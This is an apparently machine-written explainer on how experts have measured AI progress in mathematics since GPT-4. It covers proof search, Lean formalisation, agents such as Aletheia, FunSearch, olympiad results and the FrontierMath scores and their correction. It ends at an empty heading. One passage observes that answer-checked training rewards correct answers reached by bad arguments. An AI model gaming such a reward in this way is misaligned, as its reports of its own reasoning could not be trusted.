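# Gradual progress or a threshold? How experts have tracked AI in mathematics since GPT-4

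## What would it mean for AI mathematics to have crossed a threshold?

Artificial intelligence (AI) in mathematics means using computer programs for work that mathematicians have done by thought, such as spotting patterns, proving theorems and checking proofs. It is nearly as old as the computer. In the 1950s Martin Davis programmed a machine to decide whether statements in a simple form of arithmetic were true, and Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw wrote the Logic Theorist, which proved theorems in symbolic logic. Ju and Dong (2026) recount in *AI for Mathematics* that such programs stalled because the number of possible lines of argument grows exponentially as proofs get longer.

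The current wave of AI mathematics is based on language models. In March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, such models still made errors in school mathematics. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved at least 372 long-standing mathematics problems, as Hindustan Times reported in *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). People often describe a change of this size as crossing a threshold, which can mean at least four different things.

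### What a research mathematician does

A proof is an argument that a statement holds in every case. Adding many pairs of even numbers and getting an even total each time suggests that the sum of two even numbers is always even, but does not prove it. The proof is that any two even numbers can be written as 2a and 2b, where a and b are whole numbers, so their sum is 2(a + b), which is also even.

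Much of the work comes before that line. A mathematician chooses a question and searches the literature to see whether someone has already answered it. She works out examples, by hand or by computer, and looks for a property they all share. If the property holds in enough varied examples, she states it as a conjecture, a precise claim that nobody has yet proved. An open problem is a mathematical question with no published answer, and many are conjectures.

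*Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman, 2026) gives a rough model of how long it takes to search for a proof. With b possible moves at each step and a proof D steps long, trying everything takes time of the order of b^D, so ten moves and twelve steps make a trillion attempts. Working forwards from known facts and backwards from the goal until the two searches meet reduces this to about 2b^(D/2), or two million attempts in this example. The growth is still exponential, and long proofs are possible only because people invent concepts that express a whole construction in one word. Theory building means inventing and organising these concepts. According to the essay, the longest proof in one large computer library had about 600 lines in October 2025, but without definitions to shorten it, its length in basic terms would be about 10^104.

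Terence Tao, who holds the Fields Medal (often likened to a Nobel Prize), describes how a proof becomes part of standard mathematics in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), an essay based on his lecture at that year's International Congress of Mathematicians. Someone generates the proof, others verify it and explain it clearly, the community digests and accepts it, and finally it enters the theory that students learn. Tao considers this final stage the slowest and the most valuable. An AI system could generate proofs much faster without speeding up any of the later stages.

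### Language models, reasoning models and agents

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and it writes by making one prediction after another. This procedure does not check the mathematics, so the output can look like a proof but be nonsense. *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (Klowden and Tao, 2026) mentions models asserting that all odd numbers are prime. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a proof about knots that relies on a theorem from a nonexistent paper.

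A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through long intermediate steps before it answers. Its inference compute is the computation it uses to work on a problem, as opposed to the computation used to train it. Feng and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, varied the inference compute of Gemini Deep Think, the company's reasoning model, on 30 problems like those set at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They ran the model once per problem at each level of compute, so that they could not pick the best attempt, and had people grade the answers. Accuracy rose as compute grew by orders of magnitude, then levelled off. The January 2026 version matched the July 2025 version's performance with about a hundredth of the compute, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing how much compute the model used.

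An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, acting and checking its work. According to *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), it differs from a chat model because it can change files, run code and continue from the results. Feng and colleagues built an agent, Aletheia, in which a generator proposes a solution, a verifier looks for flaws and a reviser repairs them. The loop ends when the verifier approves the solution or the permitted attempts run out. Aletheia can also search the web, which made invented references much rarer, though it still sometimes credited real papers with results they did not contain. It answered fewer than 60% of a set of doctoral-level exercises, and more than 82% of those answers were correct. Feng and colleagues suspect that many researchers would accept fewer answers in exchange for greater accuracy, since checking a wrong proof takes time.

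### What Lean does and does not guarantee

Lean is a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Formalisation means rewriting a statement and its proof in such a language, and Mathlib is the shared library of definitions and proved theorems written in Lean. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) explains that Lean's core program, the kernel, takes a formal statement and a chain of deductions and checks whether the chain is correct, given the definitions and theorems already in place. A bug in the kernel could in principle let through a proof of a contradiction, from which every other statement follows. Running the proof through an independently written checker guards against this.

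The more ordinary danger is that the formal statement differs from the intended one. Fermat's last theorem says that for n greater than 2 there are no natural numbers a, b and c with aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. Klowden and Tao point out that the theorem assumes natural numbers start at 1. If the formal version lets them start at 0, then 0³ + 1³ = 1³ is a counterexample, and Lean will correctly certify that the theorem as formalized is false. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (2026) gives a subtler example, a made-up library in which "IsPrime" means prime and greater than 3. One can then prove that every number satisfying "IsPrime" leaves a remainder of 1 or 5 when divided by 6. A reader who trusts the name will wrongly believe that this also holds for 2 and 3. Such errors are easy to miss in a library too large for anyone to read through.

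A Lean check establishes that a proof proves the statement as written. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), separate evidence is needed to show whether the statement is the one people meant, whether the result is new, whether it matters, and how much a person contributed.

Formalisation used to take so much work that mathematicians formalised few results. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years, according to an October 2026 article in The Indian Express. In March 2026 Klowden and Tao still estimated that formalising a proof took five to ten times as much effort as writing it in the ordinary way. By September Anthropic, another AI company, had reported that its model Claude formalised a known proof of Fermat's last theorem in 11 days. Easier formalisation increases the number of AI proofs that people can rely on, even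 if no system gets better at finding them.

### Four things a crossed threshold can mean

On the most dramatic reading, crossing a threshold means that ability jumped, advancing much further in a single step than the earlier trend would have produced in the same time. Showing such a discontinuity takes scores from several dates, on comparable problems under comparable conditions, with one gap much larger than those before it, so a spectacular success is not enough. OpenAI's 372 problems came from 4,000 that the company posed to its agents, about 9%, and Hindustan Times notes that OpenAI has released no data on which problems the agents could not solve. Knowing how many problems were attempted, failures included, helps. But calling the result a jump would also require knowing how many of the same 4,000 an earlier model could have solved with similar compute.

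A more modest claim is that ability began to grow faster. This requires the typical gain to become larger and stay larger, even if no single gain stands out, so the evidence has to be a series of measurements from before and after the change. Those measurements are harder to interpret if developers also start allowing, say, a hundred times more inference compute per problem, because scores may then rise faster for a while even though the models are improving at the old rate.

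Steady progress can also take a system past a threshold in the strict sense, meaning a fixed standard that it either meets or does not, such as proving publishable theorems. For example, a system might become useful once it solves 60 problems on a hypothetical 100-problem test.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 10 | 22 | 34 | 46 | 58 | 70 |
| At least 60? | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

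The system solves 12 more problems each year, so it passes the bar in year 6 without any jump or acceleration. Anyone who kept only the bottom row, or ran the test only in years 1 and 6, would report a sudden change. In a real jump, the last score would be about 95, a gain of 37 after four gains of 12.

Evidence that AI has passed a bar is simpler to state, since it requires only a bar fixed beforehand and the date a system first cleared it. Avigad (2026) made a claim of this type in March when he wrote in *Mathematicians in the Age of AI* that AI can prove research-level theorems, which leaves open how quickly the systems got there. The hard part is usually fixing the bar. Tao writes the claim that AI can do research mathematics as a template: some tools, at some expense and with some human supervision, can do some tasks in some fields with some rate of success. Someone who fills in each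 "some" generously can date the crossing years earlier than someone who fills them in strictly, even though both are describing the same systems.

Finally, the consequences for the profession may have changed abruptly. Evidence of this would appear in refereeing times, hiring, journal rules and the problems that supervisors give to doctoral students. Steady improvement in AI systems can have abrupt consequences if institutions react only once the systems reach a certain level of ability. A change in price can also have consequences, even if ability stays the same. Vamsi Pritham Pingali, a mathematician at the Indian Institute of Science, told The Indian Express that the journal economy would collapse if a model that worked at the level of a Fields medallist cost $100 a month.

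Mathematicians' alarm is weaker evidence that a threshold has been crossed. *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?* (Avigad, 2026) describes a future that feels "dangerously uncertain", particularly to students and early-career researchers. After OpenAI claimed in September 2026 to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, 28 Fields medallists published an open letter against using open problems to test new models, and more than 8,000 colleagues have signed it. These reactions show that many mathematicians expect or fear a break in their working lives, but it would take the records of journals and departments to show whether that break has come.

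### How much of the work did the system do?

A bar also has to specify how much help the system may have. Four levels of autonomy cover most cases.

| Level | What people do | What the AI system does |
|---|---|---|
| Clerical help | Find the argument | Searches literature, runs calculations, drafts text, formalises a finished proof |
| Guided answer | Pose the question, suggest ideas, correct mistakes | Supplies parts of the argument |
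| Posed problem, solved alone | Pose the problem and give no mathematical hints | Finds the whole argument |
| Problem chosen as well | Set a broad field at most | Formulates the question and answers it |

A result is autonomous if an AI system found the argument after receiving the problem, with no mathematical hints from a person, but it can still be trivial. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), which has its own six-level scale, says researchers should report autonomy separately from capability, reliability and scientific significance. Feng and colleagues do this with a grid that has the AI's share of the work on one axis and significance, from negligible novelty to landmark breakthrough, on the other.

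Feng and colleagues' own results show why the grid needs to rate both autonomy and novelty. Aletheia found a general formula for eigenweights, which are certain constants in arithmetic geometry. The mathematicians who raised the question could calculate these only in some cases, and the agent used methods from another field that they did not know. People posed the question and wrote the final paper, but the agent worked out the mathematics alone, and Feng and colleagues rate the result as publishable research. The agent also solved some of the Erdős problems, a public website's collection of more than 1,000 questions posed by Paul Erdős. It solved these just as autonomously, but the grid rates the solutions as having minor or negligible novelty. In March 2026 the grid listed no results at "major advance" or above. The developers assigned these ratings themselves, though the ratings are modest.

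There is least evidence about systems that also choose the problem. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes agents, not specialised in mathematics, that started from one or two sentences about a research area and produced five papers without research input from people. AI reviewers judged the papers to be at or near the standard of a conference workshop, below that of the main conference, and rated their novelty and generality low. These ratings are uncertain because nobody had calibrated the reviewers against human decisions.

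### Ten criteria for discovery

Barkeshli and colleagues tried in April 2026 to spell out what a system would have to do at this level. Their ten criteria for autonomous mathematical discovery, in shortened form, are:

1. The agent works in an open-ended language that can express new theorems, proofs and concepts.
2. It produces proofs that others can verify.
3. It can tell whether a theorem is new, meaning hard to prove from what it already knows.
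4. It proposes new theorems and proves them.
5. It proposes new definitions and concepts.
6. It selects a few of its proposals as especially interesting. These are its discoveries.
7. It gives reasons for the selection, for example how much a theorem shortens other proofs.
8. It can produce a research programme as well as single proofs.
9. Independent tests, human judgement among them, support its selection.
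10. Left to run in a loop, adding each discovery to its knowledge, it keeps making new ones.

A system could solve every problem that people gave it and still fail most of these, because it would never have to propose a theorem, a definition or a programme. This explains how the same essay, using different bars, can place mathematical research at "a step change" and also observe that there was as yet no generally accepted case of an AI making a discovery on its own, outside searches through a space that people had defined in advance.

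The list does not yet set a clear threshold. Barkeshli and colleagues had three language models grade five existing discovery systems against it, and the graders often disagreed. When asked whether AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that evolves programs to construct mathematical objects, proposes new definitions, one model answered yes, one no and one partly. As a firmer measure, the essay suggests tracking how often people use an AI-discovered concept in their later work. Such use takes years to accumulate, so mathematicians could end up recognising only long afterwards that AI had crossed the threshold.

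## What could AI do for mathematicians between GPT-4 and the end of 2024?

Mathematicians used the first chatbots for tasks much more modest than discovery. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. Terence Tao gave ChatGPT some difficult problems soon after its release and got "pretty silly results", he told the journalist Wong (2024), in *tao on ai*. Over the next two years mathematicians tested such models on textbook exercises, gave them routine tasks and occasionally asked them for an idea. Their records are the baseline for judging later change.

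### The first systematic test

Most early reports were anecdotal. In *Mathematical Capabilities of ChatGPT*, Frieder, Pinchetti and colleagues (2023) instead tested two versions of ChatGPT, dated January 9 and January 30, 2023, on 709 prompts. They entered each prompt in a new chat and sent no follow-ups. The prompts ranged from school arithmetic to first-year graduate exercises.

| Task | Prompts | How the January 9 version did |
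|---|---|---|
| Textbook exercises, upper undergraduate to first-year graduate | 130 | Best on basic set theory and logic, much worse on the rest |
| Filling gaps in proofs | 162 | Recognised most well-known theorems, but its algebra was erratic |
| Olympiad-style problems | 101 | 75% of answers entirely wrong, none fully correct |
| Integrals | 100 | Average mark 2.51 out of 5 |
| Competition problems with short answers | 138 | 29% fully correct |
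| Definitions, names and outlines of known proofs | 78 | Average mark 4.30 at naming an object from its description |

Mathematicians on the team, from holders of master's degrees to professors, graded every answer by hand on a scale of 1 to 5. An answer got a 1 if it missed the question, a 2 if it addressed the question but was entirely wrong, a 3 if it was partly right, a 4 if it was mostly right and a 5 if it was completely right. For example, the prime divisors of 111 are 3 and 37, so "8 and 6" would get a 2 and "3 and 6" a 3. Because an entirely wrong answer could still get a 2, Frieder and colleagues set the pass mark at 3.5, halfway between 2 and 5.

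The January 9 version averaged 3.20. The January 30 version, which OpenAI had advertised as better at mathematics, averaged 3.29, and the update mostly changed which questions the model got right. GPT-4 averaged 4.15, with nearly double the share of perfect answers.

GPT-4's average comes from only 170 prompts, ten from each of the 17 files in the collection, chosen so that ChatGPT's marks on them had the same average and spread as on the whole file. *The AI Research Assistant* (Bui-Thanh, 2026) describes the evaluation as 709 graduate-level problems for both models, but GPT-4 answered only those 170, and many of the 709 were far easier than graduate level. GPT-4 passed 15 of the 17 files, falling short on the olympiad problems and on one chapter of a textbook on functional analysis, a graduate subject. The conclusion that GPT-4 could manage undergraduate mathematics but failed at graduate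 level therefore depends heavily on ten exercises from one chapter. Frieder and colleagues call the gain over ChatGPT a significant jump, but the test cannot show a discontinuity, because two versions of ChatGPT released three weeks apart are not enough to establish an earlier trend.

The wrong answers were of several kinds, and some contained a false claim at the decisive point. One exercise asked for a proof that the sum of two compact sets is compact. In the plane, a set is compact if it is bounded and includes its edges, and the sum of two sets is the set of all points obtained by adding a point of one to a point of the other. In an answer that got a 2, ChatGPT said the statement was wrong and offered a counterexample, a horizontal and a vertical line segment whose sum is a filled square. The sum is a filled square, but it includes its edges and is therefore compact.

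Other answers went wrong in the arithmetic. In one prompt, Frieder and colleagues wanted the infinite sum of 2n/3ⁿ⁺¹ and had already derived a formula for the sum of the terms n·rⁿ. ChatGPT only had to finish the calculation:

- The correct choice is r = 1/3. The formula then gives r/(1 − r)² = 3/4, and multiplying by the leftover factor 2/3 gives 1/2.
- ChatGPT chose r = 2/3, substituted infinity for the number of terms as if it were an ordinary number, and arrived at 2.

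Even with r = 2/3 the formula gives 6, so ChatGPT made a second mistake. Frieder and colleagues found almost no expressions of doubt in the models' answers, even in completely wrong ones, so a student could not tell from the tone which of two neat solutions to trust.

### Chores and half-useful hints

The same models were already useful where a mathematician could check the output quickly. In April 2023 Tao (2023) wrote on Mastodon that GPT-4 had, for the first time, definitely saved him a significant amount of tedious work. He needed statistics on about 200 speakers at an earlier International Congress of Mathematicians, and the data was in tables on web pages and in PDFs. With GPT-4 he got the data into a spreadsheet and found the right formulas in a few minutes. When a reader asked how he knew the result was right, he mentioned obvious checks, such as computing the total number of speakers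 in several ways.

In a panel discussion that OpenAI (2023) published that October, Tao said he used GPT most for secondary tasks: writing code, organising his bibliography and doing unusual formatting in LaTeX, the typesetting language of mathematical papers. He said he was not very good at these tasks but knew enough to judge the output, and that he had started to program more because getting started had become easier. Jakub Pachocki, who led the training of GPT-4, recommended it for analysing data and drawing plots, but had had little success using it for ideas.

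The models were also useful for search, as the mark of 4.30 for naming objects suggests. A mathematician who half remembers a concept can describe it, get a name and look that up in a book. Frieder and colleagues recommended the models as a search engine for people who already knew enough to spot a wrong answer.

The yield was lower for ideas. Of eight suggestions for attacking a problem, Tao said, four or five might be obvious things that he knew would not work, two might be rubbish, and one or two might be things he had not thought of. Once, when he wanted to prove an identity, the suggestions included generating functions, a standard technique that stores a sequence of numbers as the coefficients of a power series. He had not thought of it, though in hindsight it was the obvious choice. GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, surprised him more. After he split an integral into three pieces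 and wrote out how to estimate the first, Copilot correctly supplied the estimates for the other two. In that case, the model had a worked example to imitate. For long calculations without one, Tao compared GPT to an undergraduate in office hours, who can get through a complex problem if the teacher corrects every step but goes further wrong after the first uncorrected mistake.

An exchange in the replies to Tao's April post shows the limits of this help. One user had asked ChatGPT to prove that the average of two consecutive odd primes is never prime. The proof takes two lines, since the average lies strictly between the two primes and no prime lies between consecutive primes. Another user tried GPT-4, which argued that the average must be even. This misled the user, at least briefly, into calling its answer "worlds away" from ChatGPT's. A third user pointed out that 7 and 11 are consecutive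 primes with an average of 9, and that GPT-4's answer was as wrong as ChatGPT's. With more prodding, GPT-4 dropped the mistake but concluded that it could not find a proof. It readily answered a direct question about whether a prime can lie between two consecutive primes, but it did not connect that fact to the average.

### Reasoning models and Tao's test of o1

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, which it had trained to work through problems at length. Frieder and colleagues had tried a simpler version of this idea in January 2023 by changing only ChatGPT's prompts, either telling it to work step by step or wording olympiad problems more explicitly. ChatGPT then made fewer false statements and wrong computations but more errors of logic, and its average mark barely rose.

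OpenAI first trained GPT-4, like ChatGPT, to predict text, then tuned it by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of sample answers to train the model to give the kind they prefer. This improves politeness and clarity more reliably than it improves proofs, because a rater may prefer a fluent argument without noticing a flaw in it.

Developers train a reasoning model further with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes out a long attempt, the program compares the final answer with the known one, and the training makes the kind of working that succeeded more likely. Over many problems, this favours habits that lead to right answers, such as testing an intermediate result or abandoning an approach that fails. OpenAI published few details of how it trained o1, but one sample of the model's working shows such a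 habit. The model begins to state the degree of a polynomial, then stops to compute it, where an earlier model might have written down a plausible number.

Mathematics suits this training because it has many problems with short, definite answers. Frieder and colleagues note that a grader can check the final answer to such a problem and ignore the working. But this means the training rewards a correct answer even if the argument for it was bad, and it has no comparable check for ordinary written proofs, where the argument itself must be right. Lean provides such a check for formal proofs. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which combined Lean with reinforcement learning, and its geometry system, AlphaGeometry 2, together reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Bui-Thanh counts this result among the optimists' evidence.

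Tao tried a prototype of o1 on three tasks. He first repeated a vaguely worded question that could be answered by finding the right theorem in the literature. An earlier GPT model had mentioned relevant concepts but invented the details, whereas o1 identified Cramér's theorem and gave a perfectly satisfactory answer.

Tao next gave the model a challenging problem in complex analysis, the calculus of functions of complex numbers. He had previously used GPT-4 to help write up a solution to the same problem. The new model reached a correct and well-written solution, but only after "a lot of hints and prodding", as Tao put it in remarks quoted by the programmer Willison (2024) on September 15. It did not come up with the key ideas itself, and it made some serious mistakes. Tao compared the experience to advising a "mediocre, but not completely incompetent" graduate student, and said earlier models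 were closer to an actually incompetent student.

Finally, he asked o1 to start formalising a result about prime numbers in Lean by breaking it into smaller statements without proving them. The breakdown was sensible, but the code contained several errors, partly because the model's training data on Lean and Mathlib was out of date.

After the comparison with a student went viral, Tao told Wong that people had misinterpreted it and that he had not meant o1 was equivalent to a graduate student in every respect. He thought one or two more rounds of improvement might bring the models to the level of a competent graduate student, and in 2023 he had already named 2026 as the earliest date for a trustworthy AI co-author, according to Weights & Biases' *Terrance Tao's Thoughts on AI*. On the scale of autonomy, the complex analysis solution is a guided answer because Tao supplied the ideas.

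Three tasks chosen by one expert cannot give a success rate, but a small trial on MathOverflow, where mathematicians ask each other research-level questions, comes closer because it includes the failures. A user gave 15 questions from the site to o1, planning to verify each answer and post the correct ones. Tao (2025), who called the experiment unscientific, summarised the outcome the following March: one correct answer, one useful lead, one answer that the user could not verify, and 12 that mostly wasted his time as he tried to make sense of invented arguments. Tao said this matched his own experience and that pen and paper were still more efficient. He thought a better ability to detect and reject false answers would matter more than a higher success rate.

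### FunSearch: new objects without new proofs

By then, a language model within a specialised system had contributed to a new result on an open problem. Google DeepMind (2023) announced FunSearch that December and called its results the first discoveries made on open problems in the mathematical sciences using language models. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) applied it to cap sets and other problems.

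A cap set is a set of grid points with no three on a line, where a line that leaves the grid on one side re-enters on the other. In a three-by-three grid, the largest cap set has four points. Cap sets also exist in higher dimensions, with three positions along each axis, but mathematicians know the exact size of the largest one only up to dimension 6. In dimension 8 the grid has 6,561 points, and there are far too many possible selections to try them all.

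FunSearch looks for a short program that builds a good set, which is a much smaller target than the set itself. People first write a scoring program, which checks that a set is valid and counts its points, and a skeleton, which ranks all the points in the grid and then adds them in that order, skipping any that would complete a line. Only the rule for ranking the points is left open. The search then runs in a loop:

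1. FunSearch picks two earlier ranking rules from its database, favouring those with high scores, and puts them in a prompt in order of score.
2. A language model trained on code writes a new rule in the same style.
3. The scoring program runs the new rule and measures the set that it builds.
4. FunSearch discards rules that crash, take too long or give an invalid set, and stores the rest with their scores.

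The starting rule gave every point the same priority. Romera-Paredes and colleagues used about a million samples from the language model, which was not trained further during the search. FunSearch evolved several separate populations of rules to avoid settling too early on one mediocre idea, and periodically replaced the worst half of the populations with copies of good rules from the others.

| Dimension | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
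|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest cap set known before | 9 | 20 | 45 | 112 | 236 | 496 |
| Largest found by FunSearch | 9 | 20 | 45 | 112 | 236 | 512 |

People could also read the winning programs and learn from them. On the related problem of how fast the largest cap sets grow with dimension, FunSearch raised the lower bound on the growth rate from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers then noticed a symmetry in the program and restricted the search to sets with that symmetry, which raised the bound to 2.2202 and accounted for most of the gain. The new bound was the largest improvement in 20 years, although the best upper bound was still 2.756.

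The language model supplied varied candidates, and almost all of them could be wrong because the scoring program discarded the bad ones with little computation. Such a loop needs a score that rises gradually as candidates improve, so that a set of 500 points scores higher than one of 490. A proof with a gap has no obvious score of this kind, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues give this as the reason theorem proving fell outside FunSearch's scope. A valid set of 512 points shows that the maximum in dimension 8 is at least 512. Showing that no valid set of 513 exists would require an argument about every possible set, which FunSearch could not produce.

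## What do contest and benchmark scores show about the pace?

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and FrontierMath come closest to measuring how fast AI systems are improving at mathematics. The IMO, the leading contest for school pupils, has six new problems every summer and requires full proofs. FrontierMath is a benchmark, a fixed set of problems used to compare AI systems. Its problems are more advanced than the IMO's but require only answers.

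### From silver to gold at the olympiad

IMO contestants get four and a half hours for three problems on each of two days. Experts grade each proof from 0 to 7, so a perfect score is 42. Before the 2025 contest, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI progress, explained that a correct answer without a proof earns at most one point. About the top 8% of contestants win gold, which required five complete solutions in seven of the ten years before 2025 and four in the other three. Burnham called medals a "fickle metric" for AI because the cutoffs depend on how hard that year's teenagers find the problems.

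AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 reached the silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad by solving four problems, for 28 points, though they had several days to work. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem and AlphaProof the other three, including Problem 6, which almost no contestant solved. People solve Problem 6 by proving general properties of an unknown function one after another. AlphaProof instead applied the given condition over and over until it had a long, tedious case-by-case proof. Burnham thought most mathematicians would expect this approach to fail on most interesting problems.

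In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental language model had solved the first five problems, scoring 35 points, just enough for gold. Both models wrote their proofs in ordinary prose within the contest's time limit. The olympiad's coordinators graded Google DeepMind's proofs, while OpenAI had former medallists grade its own.

Burnham argued in Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) that the gold medals gave little information about progress in ability. He used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, who gives an easy problem a 5 and a "brutal" one a 50. The five solved problems were rated 5, 15, 15, 20 and 25, and the unsolved one was rated 50. AI systems had already solved harder problems than these five, including one from the USAMO, the US national olympiad, which has the same format.

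| Date | System | Contest | Rating of hardest problem solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | AlphaProof | IMO 2024 | 40 |
| May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Think | USAMO 2025 | 30 |
| July 2025 | OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's experimental models | IMO 2025 | 25 |

The 2025 contest could therefore place the new models only between 25 and 50. Publicly available models were not far behind. MathArena, a project that has people grade models' answers to new contest problems, found that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the problem rated 25 and earned much of the credit on two others. This took a lot of inference compute, because MathArena counted the best of four attempts, and in each attempt the model chose from 32 of its own solutions.

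Burnham did see an advance in reliability. The experimental models could submit only one solution per problem, and all five proofs were free of logical gaps, even though no program can check a proof written in ordinary prose.

His case is weaker for the easiest problem, because Chen's ratings measure difficulty for people. Problem 1, about lines covering a triangular array of points, is rated 5, yet no publicly available model solved it in MathArena's tests. A person can see that removing a line along one side leaves a smaller copy of the puzzle, but the experimental models needed paragraphs of algebra for this step. Burnham guessed that the models had just needed more thinking time. If so, the success came from extra inference compute rather than a new ability.

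The contests have since become too easy to measure much more progress. Before the 2025 IMO, the best generally available language models could solve two of the six USAMO problems. A year later, GPT-5.4 scored 95% on the 2026 USAMO, according to *GPT-5.4 Scores 95% on USAMO 2026*, a post on the minor website Intelligibberish. Companies also claimed perfect scores at the 2026 IMO. Such claims are more reliable when the olympiad's coordinators have graded the proofs, but even an official perfect score of 42 does not measure how well the system would do on harder problems.

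### How FrontierMath works

Epoch paid mathematicians up to $1,000 for each original problem with its solution. FT中文网's *Can ChatGPT win a Fields Medal?* reports that Epoch collected the problems over Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to keep them out of the web text used to train models. Problems in Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Tier 4, added in mid-2025, contains research-level problems that can take experts weeks.

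The model may reason at length and run Python code. It then submits a short program that returns its answer, often a whole number or a formula. It gets one point if the answer is correct and none otherwise, regardless of its reasoning. To try to rule out lucky guesses, the problem writers chose answers that are large numbers or complicated objects.

When FrontierMath launched in November 2024, each of the six models tested solved fewer than 2% of the problems, according to *FrontierMath v2* (2026) by the consultancy Digital Applied. Teams drawn from about 40 strong undergraduates and experts at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology later averaged 19% on 23 problems from Tiers 1 to 3.

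A month after the launch, OpenAI reported a score of about 25% for its o3 model, an apparent twelvefold jump, but OpenAI ran the test itself. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* says OpenAI's scores may differ from Epoch's because OpenAI may have used better supporting software or more inference compute, and because it tested on an earlier selection of 180 problems, while Epoch later used 290.

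### Tier 4 scores since July 2025

Epoch published two of the original 50 Tier 4 problems as samples and tests models on the other 48. The best model on launch day, o4-mini, solved three (6.25%), according to the Manifold prediction market *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*. By May 2026 Google's AI co-mathematician had the highest score, 48%. In September OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 97.6% for the company's new model, a figure that also appears in Epoch's data.

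Between the last two results, on June 12, 2026, Epoch replaced the test with a corrected version. Some systems have scores on both.

| Date of system or score | System | Original problems | Corrected problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | o4-mini | 6.3% | – |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | 19.5% |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | – |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | – |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 35.4% | 72.5% |
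| May 2026 | AI co-mathematician | 48% | 75.6% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | – | 87.8% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | – | 97.6% |

Small differences in the table mean little, since one problem is worth about two percentage points. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs, and eight different problems in total. Test conditions also varied. In November 2025 Epoch allowed models ten times as many tokens, the fragments of words they read and write, because they kept running out. The AI co-mathematician scored its 48% without the compute limits that applied to the other models.

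### What the correction changed

In May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath problems. After human checks, the final figure was 42%. Earlier human reviews had suggested about 5%, according to Digital Applied. Epoch corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, which left 43, two of them public.

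Some errors had led Epoch to mark correct answers wrong. In January 2026 it had already found that its grading program was at fault on one Tier 4 problem, and it gave GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2 credit for that problem. The statement of another problem was wrong.

With 19 of the 50 problems faulty, a system that always gave the true answer might have scored only about 62% on the original test, so a score of 48% was much closer to the maximum than it looked. GPT-5.5 originally scored 35.4%, or 17 correct answers out of 48. If it had failed all the faulty problems and then solved the 12 that Epoch repaired, it would have had 29 correct out of 41, or 71%, almost exactly its new score. The correction alone could therefore explain the apparent doubling of its score.

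The same caution applies to the rise from 48% in May to 97.6% in September. The AI co-mathematician scored 27.6 points higher on the corrected problems, so the two systems are only 22 points apart on the same test, rather than nearly 50. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* also compares a score from after the correction with one from before it when it contrasts Fable 5's 88% with less than 10% for Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.5.

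The errors seem to have lowered stronger models' scores proportionally more. In the table, GPT-5 Pro's score rose by about half and GPT-5.5's doubled, presumably because a weaker model would have failed many of the faulty problems even if they had been sound. The original scores therefore understated later gains more than earlier ones. Digital Applied suggests instead that the errors affected all models proportionally, which would leave the shape of the trend intact.

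The errors had also distorted a careful attempt to find the models' limits. In October 2025 Burnham pooled many runs on Tiers 1 to 3 and found that at least one run had solved 57% of the problems. The 32 runs of GPT-5 solved only one problem that no other run had solved, so more attempts seemed to add little. He concluded in Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* that the rest were mostly too hard. Epoch later corrected or removed 128 of the 300 problems in those tiers, so only 57% had been sound. The two figures may match by coincidence, since a faulty problem can still have a gradable answer, but faulty problems must account for much of the apparent limit on the models.

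Corrected scores, which give the fairest comparison, show very fast progress. GPT-5 Pro solved eight of the 41 private problems, according to LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, which uses Epoch's data. Astra, released 11 months later, solved 40. The largest increase, from GPT-5 Pro to GPT-5.5, took six months, and the original, uncorrected scores of 19% and 38% from that period suggest that the systems improved in stages.

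The launch score of under 2% does not belong in this series because it came from easier tiers, with uncorrected problems and a smaller token limit. The easier problems make the overall gain look smaller, while the corrections and the larger limit make it look bigger. Nobody can tell from the two percentages how far these effects cancel out.

### OpenAI's access to the problems

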